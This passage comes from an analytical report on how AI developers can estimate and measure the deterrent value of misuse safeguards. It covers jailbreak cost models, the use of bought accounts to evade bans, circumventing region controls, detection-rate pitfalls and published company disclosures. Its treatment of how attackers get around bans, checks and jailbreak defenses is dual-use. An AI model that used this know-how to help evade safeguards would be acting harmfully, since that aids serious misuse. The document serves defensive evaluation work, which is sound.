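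With a limit of $12 million, the developer could release the model. But if 20% of attackers, rather than 15%, were willing to invest 30 days, the assistant would add $15 million and fail the test. Nobody has measured this share for people planning serious attacks, so the developer would have to rely on a survey of experts. Clymer and colleagues describe their method as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

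The developer keeps testing after release and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes only days.

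### Where the estimate can fail

The method works best for attacks that need many requests, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to justify when a few answers can cause great harm. The remaining protection depends on the shape of E(r). If evasion takes a fifth of a day per request, someone who needs five answers is delayed by only one day, but if most of the 20 days go into finding a universal jailbreak, that person is delayed by almost the full 20. Developers should therefore look at how long the first few answers took as well as the total time.

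Sharing a jailbreak removes the delay for everyone except the person who found it. If half of the attackers in the example copied a working jailbreak from a forum, expected damage would be $32.5 million, halfway between $15 million and $50 million. News of the jailbreak might also tempt more people to try, but the simulation holds the rate of attempts fixed.

An attacker with money can shorten the delay too. If spending $480 on accounts saved the eight days that bans added in the earlier example, the attack would take 22 days. If the share of attackers willing to persist falls in a straight line from 50% at ten days to 15% at 30, then 29% would persist at 22 days, and the assistant would add $24 million a year instead of $10 million.

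R_none also has to include the other AI models an attacker could use. If open-weight models and weakly protected competitors already bring R_none to $12 million, the assistant adds only $3 million. The same reasoning would let every provider treat its own contribution as small because the others' safeguards are weak, so a government should also look at the total.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks could help a developer notice when its estimate of E(r) is out of date. The scale scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it (discoverability). A technique that is already public gets the highest discoverability score, while one that took months of specialist work gets zero. The scale doesn't count the accounts an attacker would lose while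 using the jailbreak.

A fixed scale would also reduce arguments over what counts as a jailbreak, because a developer that defines success before the test can't redefine it after seeing the result. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched, for example, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

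### Testing a check on real customers

A provider can introduce a check in stages to measure how many attackers give up and how many honest customers it drives away, which red-team tests can't show. Suppose the provider starts requiring a payment card at sign-up in half of its regions, chosen at random, and adds the other half three months later. In each half, 100,000 honest people start to sign up every month. The following results are invented.

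| Monthly result | Checked regions, before | Checked regions, after | Other regions, before | Other regions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground price of an account | $0.10 | $6 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Abusive accounts opened | 900 | 400 | 900 | 1,300 |
| Abusive accounts per thousand | 9.9 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 14.2 |
| Requests before a ban | 500 | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| Honest sign-ups abandoned | 10,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
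| Honest accounts wrongly blocked | 90 | 160 | 90 | 90 |
| Typical wait for access | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |

Abusive accounts fell by 56% in the regions with the check but rose in the other regions, mostly because attackers moved there. Using the other regions as a comparison group would therefore exaggerate the check's effect even more than the 56% figure does. Across all regions, abusive accounts fell only from 1,800 to 1,700. Attackers also made each $6 account last longer, so abusive requests fell by just 1%.

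The check drove away 8,000 more honest people a month. That is 80 for each abusive account prevented overall, though a provider that looked only at the checked regions would have calculated 16. Another 70 honest customers lost their accounts, and those who did sign up waited about 6,800 hours longer in total.

Once the other regions have the check, attackers can't avoid it by changing region, so the new total for abuse is a better measure of the check's final effect. But the provider no longer has a comparison group, and a new model or a change in demand could also explain the result. Abuse may also have moved to a competitor. To measure that, providers would have to count the same kinds of abuse, share indicators of the same campaigns, or track outcomes such as phishing messages that reach inboxes.

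Regions are convenient for a trial but easy to fake. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five cases in which users got around region controls and hid the purpose of their research. Service tiers may work better if the tier with the check offers something the other lacks, such as a higher rate limit. Attackers can also move faster than monthly figures show. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

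Some people who abandon a sign-up are dishonest. A provider could let a random tenth of new customers sign up without a card and see how they behave later. It would have to assign the exemption by device, because otherwise a program could keep signing up until it got one.

Field trials are of little use for rare, serious attacks. If a provider normally sees ten attempts a year, it will see five or fewer in about one year out of 15 by chance alone. It would also be wrong to leave a control group of suspected bioterrorists unchecked. For low-volume misuse, a provider has to rely on red-team tests, ban evaluations and market prices.

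Those prices can mislead on their own, so a provider should buy accounts before and after a change, test them, and divide each account's price by the number of requests it lasts. The daily prices in the Cambridge index can help the provider separate the effect of a new phone check from a general rise in verification prices. A lower price for a jailbreak may mean that defenses have improved, because buyers will pay less for one that stops working sooner. A jailbreak that sells for $1,000 and works for 100 days costs the buyer $10 a day. If faster patching cuts its life to three days, the price might fall to $300, but the buyer would then pay $100 a day.

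### When detections fall

The number of abusive accounts a provider detects is the number that exist multiplied by the share it catches. Suppose there are 1,000 abusive accounts and the provider catches half. After it introduces a new check, 900 remain, but their owners have learned to hide better and it catches only 20%. Detections fall by 64%, from 500 to 180, while the number of abusive accounts falls by only 10%.

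Anthropic processed 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A lack of flags from those filters therefore could not show whether the chats were safe.

A provider can check its detection rate by planting accounts that imitate known abuse. If it catches 80 of 100 in March and 40 of 100 in June, a fall in total detections between those months may reflect weaker detection rather than less abuse. Planted accounts don't test whether the provider can detect unfamiliar kinds of abuse, so it should also review a random sample of ordinary accounts. If reviewers find 20 abusive accounts among 10,000, the rate is about two per thousand, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.1. If the automated system flagged only five of those 20, it is missing most of the abuse. The drawback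 is that reviewers read the conversations of thousands of people who have done nothing suspicious.

Account lifetimes are misleading for the same reason. If banned accounts lasted 50 requests on average, but the provider missed half of all abusive accounts and those lasted 5,000, the true average would be about 2,500. Planted accounts help here too, because the provider knows about the ones it fails to ban.

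A rise in detections is also ambiguous. The almost eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans in early 2026 could reflect more abuse, better detection or stricter rules. To help separate these explanations, a provider could run its new detection system on traffic from before the change, as far as its retention rules allow.

### What companies have published

By late 2026, companies had published far more about breaking safeguards than about users returning after a ban. Anthropic's 2025 report on stronger protections against weapons misuse covered human red-teaming, its bug bounty and how well the company could respond to new jailbreaks. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its filters make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", but it did not give a price. It later reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. FAR.AI, an outside evaluator, has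 published prices for jailbreaks, but they exclude the cost of accounts.

The closest thing to a public evaluation of bans is a bounty program that OpenAI (2026) launched in March. It rewards people who find ways to evade bans and suspensions, get past controls on automation, or manipulate the signals that make an account look trustworthy. The program excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them. The announcement includes no results, and no developer appears to have published how much time or money its testers needed to replace a banned account.

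Outsiders have few ways to fill this gap. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Even established testers find that companies dispute how serious a finding is and set their own deadlines for fixing it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have said that bounty programs for jailbreaks could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

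Published data on abuse are mostly totals or individual cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from seven areas of harm. These show that the companies catch some abuse, but they can't show whether a price, a rate limit or an identity check made it rarer.

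There is a little more evidence on wrongful blocks. According to the European Commission, online platforms in the European Union have reversed 30% of 165 million appealed moderation decisions since the Digital Services Act began to apply. Anthropic's reversal rate for early 2026 was lower, at 11%, but that doesn't prove Anthropic makes fewer mistakes, since the European total also includes decisions about individual posts.

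No AI provider appears to have published a staggered trial of any of these measures. There also appear to be no public figures on how many requests abusive AI accounts make before a ban, how many honest people abandon sign-up because of a check, or how much abuse moves to another model. Providers have some reason to keep account lifetimes secret, because attackers could use them to plan how many accounts to buy. But a provider could give the figures to an outside evaluator such as AISI, which could publish whether they were rising or falling.
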